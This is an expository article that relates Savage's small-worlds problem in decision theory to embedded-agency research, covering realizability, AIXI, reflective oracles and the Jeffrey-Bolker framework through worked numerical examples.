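# Savage's small-worlds problem in embedded agency and AI alignment

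## Savage's small worlds and agents smaller than their world

Savage's small-worlds problem in decision theory is to say when the option that comes out best in a simplified description of a situation would also come out best in a complete one. People weighing a decision leave out most of what might matter when they describe their situation. The American statistician Leonard Savage raised the problem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954; second edition 1972), which gave Bayesian decision theory its best-known axioms. The problem has a counterpart in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. An AI system that is part of the world it acts in is smaller than that world, so any model it uses must leave things out.

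### States, consequences and acts

Savage describes a decision in terms of states, consequences and acts. A state is a description of whatever the person is uncertain about that leaves out nothing relevant. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state. In Savage's example, five good eggs are in a bowl and you must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. The states are "good" and "rotten". Breaking the egg into the bowl gives you a six-egg omelet if it is good and no omelet if it is rotten. Breaking it into a saucer gives you a six-egg omelet if it is good and a five-egg omelet if it is rotten, with a saucer to wash either way. Throwing it away gives you a five-egg omelet either way, and wastes the egg if it is good.

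Seven postulates then constrain the person's preferences among acts. The first requires those preferences to form a consistent ranking. The second comes from what Savage calls the sure-thing principle. For example, a businessman who would buy a property if the Republicans won the next election, and would also buy it if the Democrats won, should buy it now. As Gaifman and Liu (2018) summarise in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, preferences that satisfy the postulates determine a probability for each event (a set of states) and a utility for each consequence, and they rank acts by expected utility. In simple cases, an act's expected utility is the utility of each possible consequence times its probability, added up. The probabilities are personal, so two people can satisfy every postulate and still assign different probabilities to the egg being rotten.

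The choice of world determines how much a state describes. If only one egg in a dozen is brown, and only the brown one interests you, you can take either that egg or the whole dozen as your world. "The brown egg is rotten" is a complete state of the smaller world, but it corresponds to 2,048 states of the larger one, because each of the other eleven eggs may be good or rotten. A smaller world in this sense ignores some distinctions between states but doesn't exclude any states. Savage thought that using the larger of two worlds does no harm in principle, and he was tempted to always use the entire history of the universe. His main objection was that nobody can say precisely what that is.

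### When a small world gives the right answer

Section 5.5 of the book discusses this difficulty. Savage's theory idealizes a person as making one decision in a lifetime, how to live, but real people divide it into smaller decisions. Savage imagines a man named Jones who must choose between a sedan, a convertible and keeping a thousand dollars. These seemingly definite consequences are gambles on everything left out of the obvious analysis, which treats them as three sure enjoyments. For example, the convertible's value to Jones depends on whether he gets to spend his long vacation somewhere warm, and any car is a bad buy if illness in the family is about to cost him money.

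Savage defined a small world in terms of a grand world, the fullest description of the world, which includes every distinction that matters to the agent. A small world partitions the grand world's states into cells and treats each cell as a single state. It also has its own short list of consequences. Each of these is really a grand-world act, so its worth still varies with details that the cells leave out.

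An invented example shows what can go wrong. Two cells, B1 and B2, each have probability 1/2. A prize is worth 10 on average in B1 and 30 in B2, perhaps because the prize is a convertible and B2 is a warm year. Getting no prize is worth 0. A bet on B1 gives the prize if B1 is true and nothing otherwise, and a bet on B2 works the same way. In the grand world, the bet on B1 is therefore worth half of 10, or 5, and the bet on B2 is worth half of 30, or 15. A coarse agent that does not see that the prize's value depends on the cell values the prize at its overall average, 20. It values each bet at 10 and is indifferent between them.

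| Act | Value in the grand world | Small-world value with probabilities 1/2 and 1/2 | Small-world value with probabilities 1/4 and 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on B1 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Bet on B2 | 15 | 10 | 15 |

The last column shows the problem. The correct preferences look coherent from inside the small world because an expected-utility calculation reproduces them, but it does so only with probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4, which are not the probabilities of B1 and B2. An onlooker who inferred the agent's beliefs from well-chosen bets would conclude that it thought B2 three times as likely as B1, although a good forecaster would call them equally likely.

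The general condition is short. Let P be the grand-world probability, and let u be the small-world utility, which gives each small-world consequence its average worth over the whole grand world. Suppose that within any cell B, swapping consequence d for consequence c raises expected value by

k(B) × [u(c) − u(d)],

where k(B) is a positive number that may differ between cells but is the same for every pair of consequences. Now take any small-world act f and compare it with receiving d whatever happens. The gain from f is the sum, over all cells, of P(B) × k(B) × [u(f(B)) − u(d)], where f(B) is the consequence that f attaches to B. The part that involves d is the same for every act, so it cannot affect the ranking. What remains is an expected utility in which each cell has a weight proportional to P(B)k(B). These weights are the small world's own probabilities, and they equal P only if k is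 the same in every cell. In the example k is 1/2 in B1 and 3/2 in B2, which gives the weights 1/4 and 3/4.

Savage reached the same result in different notation and named the two outcomes. A small world that satisfies all seven postulates is a pseudo-microcosm. It is a real microcosm only if its probabilities and utilities also agree with those of the grand world. Savage found that the utilities always agree, but the probabilities agree exactly when the expected difference between any two consequences is the same within each cell as it is overall. This is the condition above with k equal to 1 everywhere, the only constant value k can take when u is the overall average. So the coarse agent was right to value the prize at 20 but wrong to combine that figure with the true probabilities of the cells.

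However, two cells are too few to satisfy all of Savage's postulates, because the sixth requires events of arbitrarily small probability and therefore infinitely many states. With two cells, someone who saw only that the agent prefers the bet on B2 could infer that B2 has the larger weight, but not that the weight is 3/4. Savage's own counterexample has infinitely many states. Its grand-world states are the points of a unit square, its small-world states are the vertical lines, and its consequences are zero and multiples of one fixed positive function on the square. If that function equals 10 on the left half and 30 on the right, the counterexample reproduces the prize example with as many thin vertical strips as the sixth postulate needs. The left half has area 1/2 and small-world probability 1/4.

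Some small worlds fail earlier because they violate Savage's postulates. If the example has a second prize worth 20 in both cells, a bet on either cell for that prize is worth 10, which fits equal probabilities. Bets for the first prize fit probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4, so no single set of probabilities fits both prizes. Savage's fourth postulate excludes such cases. His third excludes reversals of preference, as when a shopper prefers a bathing suit to a tennis racket but would change her mind on learning that the picnic was nowhere near water. Savage's remedy was to describe the consequences in more detail, such as a swim with friends or an afternoon on the sand with a useless racket. He thought a modest enlargement of this kind would turn almost any small world into a pseudo-microcosm.

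It would not necessarily produce a real microcosm, and Savage admitted that he had no practical way to check for one. Checking seems to require the grand-world model that the small world was supposed to replace. A small world would qualify if two of its consequences had fixed and different values in every grand-world state, but Savage doubted that anything in life is so definite. Gaifman and Liu raise a related doubt about his wider theory, which assumes that every consequence has a constant act, one that delivers it in every state. A traveller, for example, cannot arrive by plane in the state where the airline cancels the flight. They prove that utilities for acts with finitely many outcomes can be derived from a much weaker assumption, that there are two constant acts of different worth.

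Savage felt secure in the case of a lottery. The number drawn has no bearing on what a car is worth to the winner, so k is the same for every number. He thought the danger of mistaking a pseudo-microcosm for a real microcosm was remote, yet he called his failure to find a usable test "ground for caution". His optimism is hard to share for decisions that do not resemble lotteries. The prize example needs only a prize whose worth depends on the event the agent is betting on, and Jones's convertible is one.

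### Binmore and Shafer on the restriction to small worlds

Savage also limited his theory because he thought it could not feasibly be applied in full. He associated it with the proverb "Look before you leap". Taken to the extreme, following the proverb would mean choosing a policy for the rest of one's life, in every detail, after considering every possible state of the world. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" and said that people cannot even plan a picnic or play chess that way. They cross most bridges when they come to them, which for Savage meant confining attention to a world small enough that they can look before they leap. He could give no rule for selecting such worlds and left the choice to judgment and experience.

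The economist Ken Binmore has built a critique of modern Bayesianism on these remarks. In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Binmore (2017) reports Savage as saying that it would be "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply his theory outside a small world. This slightly overstates what Savage wrote. He applied both phrases to the proverb carried to extremes, then argued that the proverb was still the right subject for his theory, and he used the grand decision as his guiding idealization throughout. But Binmore's reading is plausible, since the theory formalizes the proverb, and Savage's son likewise writes in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020) that his father meant the axiomatic approach to yield optimal choices only in small worlds.

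Savage's postulates ensure that beliefs are consistent, but not that they are accurate. Binmore explains why someone might still want to satisfy them. He imagines a person, Alice, who starts with gut feelings, works out what she would believe after each piece of news she might receive, and revises her beliefs until they no longer contradict each other. The resulting probabilities deserve some trust, and updating them by Bayes' rule makes sense because she has already considered every piece of news. In a large world she cannot do this. When something happens whose implications she never explored, such as the credit crunch of 2007–2008, she would be foolish not to think again, and her old probabilities do not determine her new ones.

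Binmore changes the meaning of the term. In Savage's section 5.5, a small world is a coarser version of some larger one, whatever its size. Binmore uses the term for a world that the agent can survey completely. He counts any game as one almost by definition, although chess was one of Savage's examples of a task too big for "look before you leap". Here "small world" keeps Savage's meaning, and Binmore's point becomes the further difficulty that an agent may have no fuller description against which to check its coarse one.

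The statistician Glenn Shafer drew a different lesson in *Savage Revisited* (1986), arguing that people construct their small worlds, probabilities and preferences rather than finding them ready-made. An expected-utility analysis is then an argument by analogy. It compares the problem at hand with that of a gambler in a pure game of chance, and the comparison may or may not be convincing. This fits the mathematics rather well, since the analogy holds for Savage's lottery but breaks down in the prize example, because a gambler's chips do not change in value with the fall of the coin. Shafer gave up the claim that an expected-utility analysis binds any rational person, and held that other kinds of argument are better in some problems.

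Economists have also asked what happens when the person constructing the small world has limited abilities. In *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, Grant and Quiggin (2008) consider a decision-maker whose awareness grows over time. They look for conditions under which the picture available to this decision-maker is an adequate small world for a given decision. Such a decision-maker is similar to the agents that worry alignment researchers.

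### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of rational agents, introduces its subject through two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game that he sees on a screen and affects only through the controller. The game is simple enough to fit in his head. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change and is made of the same material as everything around her. The survey calls Alexei "dualistic" because he stands outside his environment, is larger than it, and has no need to reason about himself. It also describes AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent with unlimited computing power, as dualistic, and finds the same assumptions throughout the leading theories of rational agency.

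Emmy is an embedded agent, which means she is part of the environment she models and acts on. *Embedded Agency (full-text version)* lists four features of such agents: they lack well-defined input and output channels, are smaller than their environment, can reason about themselves and improve themselves, and are made of parts similar to those of the environment. These features are related. For example, an environment much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, which makes it unclear where the agent's outputs end.

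The second feature recalls Savage. His person uses a small world because a large one is unwieldy, and can always add a few distinctions when the stakes justify the effort. Emmy can do that too, but only up to a limit. To represent every state of a finite world with a different internal configuration, she would need at least as many configurations as the world has states. She has fewer, because each state of the world combines a configuration of Emmy with a configuration of everything else. Whatever model she uses, some of its states will lump together many states of the world. Savage also assumed that his person makes no mistakes in logic and is never uncertain about a mathematical question that logic can settle. Neither assumption holds for Emmy, who has finite time and memory.

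Few alignment texts make the connection explicitly. The one that most clearly links the problem to Savage by name is *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein, 2025), which criticises his framework as a theory for agents that are part of the physical world. It prefers the Jeffrey-Bolker framework, where beliefs and preferences are both about propositions, including propositions about the agent's own acts. It requires that an agent can represent every proposition it can entertain, including those about itself, and that it need not consider events it deems impossible. Neither requirement is the agreement condition of section 5.5. *Embedded World-Models*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, lists neighbouring problems under other names, such as "high-level models" and "multi-level models".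 These problems therefore resemble Savage's in structure, but only partly. The cells of a small world cover every state of the grand world, so one of them always contains the true state, whereas an embedded agent's prior may also fail to give the true environment any probability, which violates the assumption called realizability.

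## The case in "Embedded Agency" that Bayesian guarantees fail

A Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to a set of hypotheses and updates them as evidence arrives. The usual guarantees that it will learn well assume realizability, which means that the agent's prior gives the true environment nonzero probability. In *Embedded Agency* (2018), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant argue that an embedded agent cannot rely on this assumption. An agent larger than its environment could hold an exact model of it, or of every candidate environment if it were unsure which one it was in. But an embedded agent is part of its environment, so an exact model of the environment would have to contain an exact model of the agent, which alone would be as big as the whole agent.

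Demski and Garrabrant also qualify the argument by pointing out that a short description can determine a very large object, as a few lines of code determine the first trillion digits of π. A small agent might therefore know the true physics and starting conditions of its universe but be able to work out only roughly what follows from them. They call this kind of ignorance logical uncertainty. It is a serious problem for a Bayesian because Bayes' rule needs the probability that each hypothesis assigns to each observation. An agent that cannot work out these probabilities does not know how much to raise or lower its confidence in a hypothesis when an observation arrives.

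A commenter on MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, a web version of the same argument, asked why the agent could not use a low-resolution simulation of itself, much as people do when they imagine how a conversation will go. The reply was that the agent would have to reason approximately about the results of its own computations, which again requires an account of logical uncertainty.

### What survives without realizability

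One guarantee does not depend on realizability. Let π(h) be the prior probability of hypothesis h, and let h(e) be the probability that h gives to the whole sequence of observations e. The agent's own probability for e is the sum of π(h) × h(e) over all its hypotheses, so it is at least as large as any single term:

agent's probability of e ≥ π(h) × h(e)

Now measure predictive loss as minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, which makes confident mistakes expensive. Taking logarithms gives

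agent's loss ≤ loss of h − ln π(h).

If h started with probability 1/1,000, the agent can fall at most ln 1,000, or about 6.9, behind it, however long the sequence. This bound holds even if every hypothesis is false. Demski and Garrabrant compare the hypotheses to experts whom the agent trusts according to their track records. The agent predicts almost as well as its best expert, but even that expert may predict poorly.

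Suppose that a coin is fair, but a Bayesian agent considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 25% of the time or 75% of the time. Each has a prior probability of 1/2. Heads are three times as likely under the 75% hypothesis, so every head multiplies the odds in favour of that hypothesis by 3 and every tail divides them by 3. The log odds therefore move up or down by ln 3 with each flip.

| Heads minus tails so far | Odds for "75% heads" against "25% heads" | Agent's probability of heads on the next flip |
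|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1 to 81 | 0.26 |
| −1 | 1 to 3 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 81 to 1 | 0.74 |

With a fair coin, the lead of heads over tails never settles and keeps changing sign forever. After 100 flips it averages about 8 in one direction or the other, and a lead of 8 gives the agent odds of 6,561 to 1 in favour of one of two false hypotheses. Later the agent will be just as sure of the other. Yet its total loss never exceeds that of the better hypothesis by more than ln 2, about 0.69. This bound does not cover the hypothesis that the coin is fair, because that is not one of the agent's hypotheses. Compared with that hypothesis, the agent's extra loss averages about 0.14 per flip in the long run, so the total grows without limit.

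Demski and Garrabrant list five things that can go wrong without realizability, and the coin illustrates two. The agent's beliefs can oscillate forever, and its probabilities may not be calibrated, meaning that events it calls 75% likely need not happen 75% of the time. When the agent is nearly sure of the 75% hypothesis, someone who knows that the coin is fair can charge it 70 cents for a bet that pays a dollar on heads, gaining an average of 20 cents per bet. The agent is wrong about the coin but still coherent, in the sense that no combination of bets guarantees it a loss.

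The other items on the list are bad estimates of statistics such as the mean, bad estimates of quantities the agent never observes directly, and failure to identify what causes what. Estimates of the mean matter most for decisions, because an expected utility is a mean. Suppose a lottery pays a million dollars with probability 1/1,000, and the agent's best hypothesis puts the chance at 1/10,000. The agent values a ticket at $100 instead of $1,000, although its predictive loss is only about 0.0014 per draw higher than it would be with the true probability. Making the prize a thousand times larger would multiply the valuation error by a thousand without changing the predictive loss.

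Adding the missing hypothesis would fix the coin problem, but it is not a Bayesian update, because Bayes' rule only moves probability among hypotheses the agent already has. MIRI concludes that embedded agents are non-Bayesian, and that this has a drawback. According to the standard betting argument for Bayes' rule, an agent that changes its beliefs in any other way can act on Monday in ways that work against its actions on Tuesday. Binmore's Alice faces the same difficulty when something happens that she never considered, though the MIRI text does not make this comparison.

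### AIXI and the difference between predicting and acting

Marcus Hutter's AIXI, the ideal learner mentioned earlier, shows what can be proved about an agent of unlimited size. Its hypotheses are computer programs that turn the agent's actions into observations and rewards. Its Solomonoff prior comes from running random coin flips as a program on a universal Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that can run any program. A program ℓ bits long therefore has weight 2^−ℓ, so shorter programs count for more. AIXI drops the programs that contradict what it has seen, then picks the action with the highest expected total reward up to some horizon, assuming it will also act well later.

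The loss bound shows that AIXI is an excellent predictor. If a rival predictor's program is 1,000 bits long, its total loss can never be more than 1,000 ln 2, or about 693, below AIXI's. The bound holds against every computable predictor, whether or not a program generates the world, so Demski and Garrabrant resist the common description of AIXI as assuming that the world is computable.

They know of no comparable result for AIXI's actions. If nature draws the environment from the Solomonoff prior, AIXI gets the highest expected reward, but that nearly restates its definition. They cite Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), for a stronger result about a variant that uses Thompson sampling. This variant picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. In any environment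 that a program with access to random numbers could produce, the variant's actions become as good as possible in the long run. Both results assume realizability.

Actions are harder because experience corrects only the forecasts that the agent tests. If it never tries an action, it can be wrong about the results forever without increasing its predictive loss. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, show that this can happen even when realizability holds. Two agents repeatedly play matching pennies, a game in which each shows one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match and the other wins if they differ. Neither knows the rules, and each has a "dogmatic" prior that makes it nearly certain that it will never be rewarded again if it breaks a particular habit. One keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, and the other always shows heads. Either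 could win every round by changing its habit, but neither thinks trying is worth the risk. Thompson sampling prevents this through its constant randomness.

Demski and Garrabrant say they are worried about AIXI's size, not that the real world might be uncomputable. AIXI defines rationality through an agent far larger than the environment it has to learn about. They accept that a theorist may study a model nobody could run if it helps explain models that people can run, but they think AIXI's size makes it too unlike an embedded agent to do this. An embedded agent has problems that AIXI never faces, so it needs more than an approximation of AIXI's solution.

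### Players who must predict each other

An agent faces one of these problems when it shares its world with other agents. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone drawing a map of a road's final route while the builders, who can see the map, are determined to prove it wrong, so no map can be accurate. Rock-paper-scissors creates a similar paradox if the players want to win and can predict each other better than chance. A player who foresees rock will play paper, but an opponent who foresees that will play scissors. Game theory resolves this with a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, each player chooses each move with probability 1/3. But this solution assumes the players know how their opponents behave, without explaining how they could learn it.

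Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer gave an answer in 1993 for infinitely repeated games. They showed that players will come to play something close to a Nash equilibrium if each is a Bayesian whose prior gives some probability to the strategies the others actually use. They called this condition a grain of truth. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies for which the condition can hold. The class must include the players' best replies to their beliefs about which strategies in it the others use, or the players will be wrong about each other from the start.

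Leike and colleagues illustrate this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. In one class of strategies, a player cooperates until a set round, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. A Bayesian who expects only these strategies from an opponent will choose one of them too. But if the class also includes tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best reply is no longer in the class. They call this typical, since a Bayesian agent usually needs to be more powerful than its environment, and two players cannot each be more powerful than the other.

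Reflective oracles remove this difficulty. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that a program can query about whether a given program outputs 1 with probability greater than some number p, even if the given program consults the same oracle. This could create a liar paradox, because a program could ask whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0 and then do the opposite. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, proved that a consistent oracle still exists. It must answer correctly when the probability is above or below p, but it may answer at random when the two are equal. If it answers the paradoxical program's question yes or no with equal chances, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time. The probability then equals p, which is 1/2 in this case, so the random answer is allowed.

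Leike and colleagues consider the class of all environments that a program with access to such an oracle can compute. The class includes the Bayesian mixture of all its environments, and Bayes-optimal strategies are also computable with the oracle. Each agent can therefore give some probability to opponents as powerful as itself. In matching pennies, an agent can ask the oracle which side has the higher expected reward. If the expected rewards are equal, the oracle answers at random, which makes the agent's play as unpredictable as the equilibrium requires. Agents that use Thompson sampling come to play approximate best replies to each other even when they do not know what game they are playing.

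Demski and Garrabrant point out that agents in this framework need unlimited processing power, as AIXI does, and so know every consequence of their beliefs. Leike and colleagues call their solution "purely theoretical", although they prove that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a program can print a series of guesses that converges on the oracle's answers. However, nobody watching the program can tell how close its latest guess is.

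Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) found that the 2016 paper had not fully proved its claim about Kalai and Lehrer's setting, where ordinary Bayesian players know the game but not each other's strategies. They supply the proof in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, and show that the players need not know that their opponents are Bayesians. They also build an agent that is uncertain about its own future choices and has consistent beliefs about them, which is limit-computable like the rest of the construction.

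Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify the assumption that all the players consult the same oracle. They suggest that it might suit members of a common culture, or the parts of a single mind. They also see no convincing reason for a Bayesian to start at an equilibrium. For example, someone whose opponent has usually played rock might naturally play paper.

These results separate two difficulties that *Embedded Agency* treats together. They show that realizability can hold even when an agent shares its environment with equally powerful agents and models itself. They are much less useful for an agent that, like Emmy, has limited time and memory.

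### Coarse models that are true and false models that work

The survey comes closest to Savage's question in a short passage on high-level models, which describe the world in terms of objects such as tables and chairs. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that an agent has several probabilistic models of the same world, some more accurate than others. Limited processing power forces it to rely mostly on the less accurate ones, so it must decide when to switch to a better one. The models do not match perfectly and may contradict each other. A contradiction may be harmless, because the less accurate model is known to be an approximation, or it may mean that one of the models needs serious revision. They write that standard probability theory gives no very good account of this.

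The passage does not mention Savage, but he faced a similar choice in deciding whether a small world was good enough or needed enlarging. His condition in section 5.5 is more precise than anything in the passage, because he states exactly when a coarse model's probabilities match those of a finer one. The passage is broader in that Demski and Garrabrant allow the finer model to be wrong too, whereas Savage keeps the larger world fixed. A commenter under *Embedded World-Models* added that some models are neither coarser nor finer than each other. One might group people into families and another into organisations or ideologies. In Savage's terms, these are different partitions of the same states.

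Replacing a model can also disturb an agent's goals. In an ontological crisis, things the agent values do not appear in its better model. Suppose a programmer defines an agent's goals in terms of classical physics, and the agent then discovers that some other physics is correct. It has to work out what its old goals mean in the new terms. Demski and Garrabrant think that everything humans value exists only in high-level models. This protects human values when physics changes, since concepts like friendship are not defined in terms of atoms, but MIRI's version adds that a radical change at the high level could still disturb them. Savage's theory has no counterpart to this problem, because his grand world already includes every distinction that matters to the agent.

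Realizability and Savage's agreement condition are therefore different requirements. Realizability concerns how an agent's prior relates to the world. The agreement condition compares a coarse description with a fine one, and it could hold even if both were wrong. A model can satisfy either requirement without the other. The coarse agent in the prize example, for example, had the correct probability for each cell but misjudged the bets.

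The agent in the coin example can choose correctly even though both its hypotheses are false and its beliefs never settle. Suppose it must choose between ten cents and a bet that pays a dollar on heads. The bet is worth 50 cents, and the agent always values it at between 25 and 75 cents, so it correctly takes the bet every time. If the sure payment is 40 cents instead, the agent wrongly takes the payment whenever it has seen more tails than heads. Whether a false model is good enough depends on the options, as it does for a small world. The failures listed in *Embedded Agency* are therefore a reason to distrust an embedded agent's decisions in general, but they do not show that any particular decision is bad.

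### Whether an ideal theory can guide a limited agent

A more radical criticism is that theories of this kind are of no use to an embedded agent. nostalgebraist makes it in *When does rationality-as-search have nontrivial implications?*, a post that began as a comment on *Embedded World-Models*. The post starts from the set of strategies that an agent could carry out. Under a typical ideal theory, the agent searches this whole set, finds the strategies that do best given its observations, and follows them. But that search is usually not itself in the set. For instance, the Solomonoff prior ranges over computable predictors, but no computer can carry out the full calculation.

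Any agent that someone can build follows just one of the practical strategies. It may average several models or prefer simple ones, but any such method that a computer can carry out is already part of its strategy. The ideal theory then describes only the extra benefit of doing such things in a way that no computer could. On this view, it is also misleading to say that good agents approximate the ideal. A strong chess player often makes the same moves as someone who consulted every possible player and weighted their advice by past results, but chooses them without doing anything like that.

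A commenter replied with a different example from chess. Full minimax search follows every line of play to the end of the game, assuming that each side makes its best move. It plays perfectly but takes far too long to run. A program that looks only a few moves ahead and then judges the position by a rough rule still plays decent chess. This practical method seems to have come from the idea of full search.

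In reply, nostalgebraist argued that one ideal can have many different approximations, and that being an approximation does not explain why one of them works. He compared them to infinite series for π. Ten terms of the series 4 − 4/3 + 4/5 and so on give 3.04, while ten terms of another give 3.142. Both converge on π, so the difference in accuracy must come from the series themselves. Similarly, how well a chess program plays by looking five moves ahead depends on facts about chess and about the program's rule for judging positions, which the definition of perfect play leaves out.

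This answer is convincing but limited. It shows that an ideal does not guarantee that its approximations are good, but the minimax example shows that researchers can still use an ideal to decide which approximations to try. Reflective oracles are an exception to the claim that the ideal rule lies outside the set it searches, because their class of strategies contains its own Bayes-optimal members. This holds only for agents with unlimited computing power, so reflective oracles cannot explain why one limited agent is better designed than another.

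Demski and Garrabrant would accept part of the criticism, since they too deny that an embedded agent is just a rough copy of AIXI. Unlike nostalgebraist, they hope for a theory of rational belief that is as strong for embedded agents as Bayesian theory is for agents outside their world. Nostalgebraist does not discuss Savage, but the criticism also applies to him, because an agent without a grand-world model cannot check Savage's agreement condition.

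## The case for replacing Savage's framework with Jeffrey and Bolker's

Savage's agreement condition compares a small world with a grand world, which an embedded agent does not have. One response is to adopt a decision theory without a grand world. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed such a theory in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), and the mathematician Ethan Bolker gave it axioms a year later. In the Jeffrey-Bolker framework, the propositions an agent believes and ranks can be as simple as "it will rain" or "I will buy the convertible", and none has to describe the world completely.

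### Valuing events instead of worlds

Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, argues for Jeffrey and Bolker's framework by criticizing a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, an agent's beliefs are about possible physical configurations of the universe. Its preferences come from a utility function that gives each configuration a number, which a computer program could calculate to any desired accuracy. Demski had heard people defend the whole view only in conversation, but he thought many others assumed much of it. The view is demanding because, if the universe is made of quarks and the agent cares about beauty, its utility function must be able to detect beauty in a description of quarks.

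The view also rules out some preferences that are easy to state. In Demski's example, pressing a button on any day is worth 10, and never pressing it is worth −10. A possible world is then an endless string of digits, with a 1 for the day you press the button and a 0 for every other day. No program can compute this utility function from the string. A program could output 10 as soon as it found a 1, but if you never press the button, it would read zeros forever and could never safely output −10, because the next digit might be a 1.

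An agent that evaluates events needs only a probability that it will ever press the button. Suppose it starts with a probability of 1/4 for pressing on the first day, 1/8 for the second and so on, which leaves 1/2 for never pressing. Its prospects are worth 0 on average. After one day without a press, the probability that it will ever press falls to 1/3 and its prospects are worth −3.3. After three days, the figures are 1/9 and −7.8. Pressing the button today is always worth 10, so the agent presses it without ever having to evaluate a complete world. Demski does not claim that this solves the underlying logical puzzle, which is that an agent may be unable to work out from its own source code whether it will ever act.

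In a review of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected that the calculation is easy only because the probabilities are convenient. In her counterexample, the world begins with a randomly chosen computer program, and the agent presses the button on day n if the program halts after n steps. A computer can easily simulate this process, but no program can compute the probability that the agent ever presses the button, because it equals the probability that a random program halts, known as Chaitin's constant. Kosoy also doubted that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions, and thought researchers should first understand the computable ones better.

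Demski later admitted to setting up a "false dichotomy" by combining several points. One was that beliefs can be about events without any underlying worlds, and another was that values can too. The point about computability was separate, and it is the only one that Kosoy's counterexample weakens, since an agent could have computable preferences and still have no use for complete worlds.

### Desirability and the partition rule

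Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, sets out the mathematics. The agent's propositions form a set that is closed under "and", "or" and "not", except that the impossible proposition has no place in the preference ranking. Each proposition A has a probability P(A) and a second quantity v(A), which may be negative. Both quantities add up over incompatible propositions. The desirability of A is

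U(A) = v(A) / P(A).

So v(A) is simply probability times desirability. Now divide A into incompatible propositions A₁, A₂ and so on, which together cover every way A could be true. Then v(A) is the sum of P(Aᵢ) × U(Aᵢ), and dividing by P(A) gives the partition rule:

U(A) = the sum of P(Aᵢ given A) × U(Aᵢ).

The answer is the same however A is divided. Utility and expected utility are also the same, because every desirability is an average over more specific possibilities. Savage gave a refreshing swim with friends as an example of a consequence. Broome points out that the value of the swim depends on the chance of getting cramp, and the value of swimming with cramp depends on the chance of drowning.

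Bolker's axioms make this process endless. They require the set of propositions to be atomless, meaning that every proposition can be split into more specific ones. There are therefore no final consequences and no most detailed description of the world, so there is no grand world in that sense. But an embedded agent with finite memory cannot hold infinitely many propositions. A commenter on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* suggested skipping Bolker's theorem and adopting the partition rule directly, along with the usual rules of probability. This works for a finite set of propositions, whose most detailed members are only the ones the agent does not divide further.

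Bolker needed the stronger assumptions because he started from preferences alone and derived probabilities and desirabilities from them. His main axiom, averaging, applies when A and B are incompatible. If you prefer A to B, "A or B" must rank strictly between them, and if you are indifferent between them, "A or B" must rank equally with both. For example, someone who prefers one museum to another should rank "I visit one or the other" between the two visits.

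Another axiom, impartiality, concerns a test for equal probability. Suppose A and B are equally desirable, and C is better than both and incompatible with them. If A is less probable than B, then "A or C" is better than "B or C", because C is more likely given "A or C" than given "B or C". If the two combinations are equally good, A and B must be equally probable. Impartiality requires the test to give the same result whichever C is used. Jeffrey admitted that "the axiom is there because we need it" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*). In *The Logic of Decision*, a talk named after Jeffrey's book, Bolker (1998) listed doing without the axiom as a philosophical challenge. Broome finds it no worse than Savage's fourth postulate, which does a similar job.

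### The prize example without a grand world

In the prize example, the cells B1 and B2 are equally likely, and the prize is worth 10 in B1 and 30 in B2. Let F be the proposition "I take the bet on B1". Taking the bet does not affect which cell is true, so "F and B1" and "F and B2" are equally likely. The first has a desirability of 10, because the agent wins the prize, and the second has a desirability of 0. The partition rule gives F a desirability of 5. By the same reasoning, the bet on B2 has a desirability of 15.

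A different division gives the same result. Suppose warm and cold weather are equally likely in either cell, and the prize in B1 is worth 16 if it is warm and 4 if cold. The bet on B1 then has a desirability of 8 in warm weather and 2 in cold, and the average is again 5.

This improves on Savage's framework, in which the small world could reproduce the correct preferences only by giving the cells probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4. The Jeffrey-Bolker framework reproduces them with the true probabilities, and without listing everything that might affect the prize's worth. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, explicitly connects this advantage to small worlds. Savage's formula is sure to be correct only for grand-world decisions, in which the state and the act together determine everything the agent cares about. Joyce concludes that a theory for the decisions people actually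 face must give the same answer under every partition.

But the calculation worked because the agent already had the values 10 and 30. The coarse agent, which values the prize at 20 in both cells, still gives each bet a desirability of 10, however it divides the propositions. Its preferences satisfy every Jeffrey-Bolker axiom, yet it is indifferent between a bet worth 5 and a bet worth 15. The framework therefore solves only part of the small-worlds problem. It shows how to calculate correctly with coarse propositions, but the accuracy of the results depends on how accurately the agent estimates those propositions' values. Checking those estimates may require the same detail that the coarse description left out.

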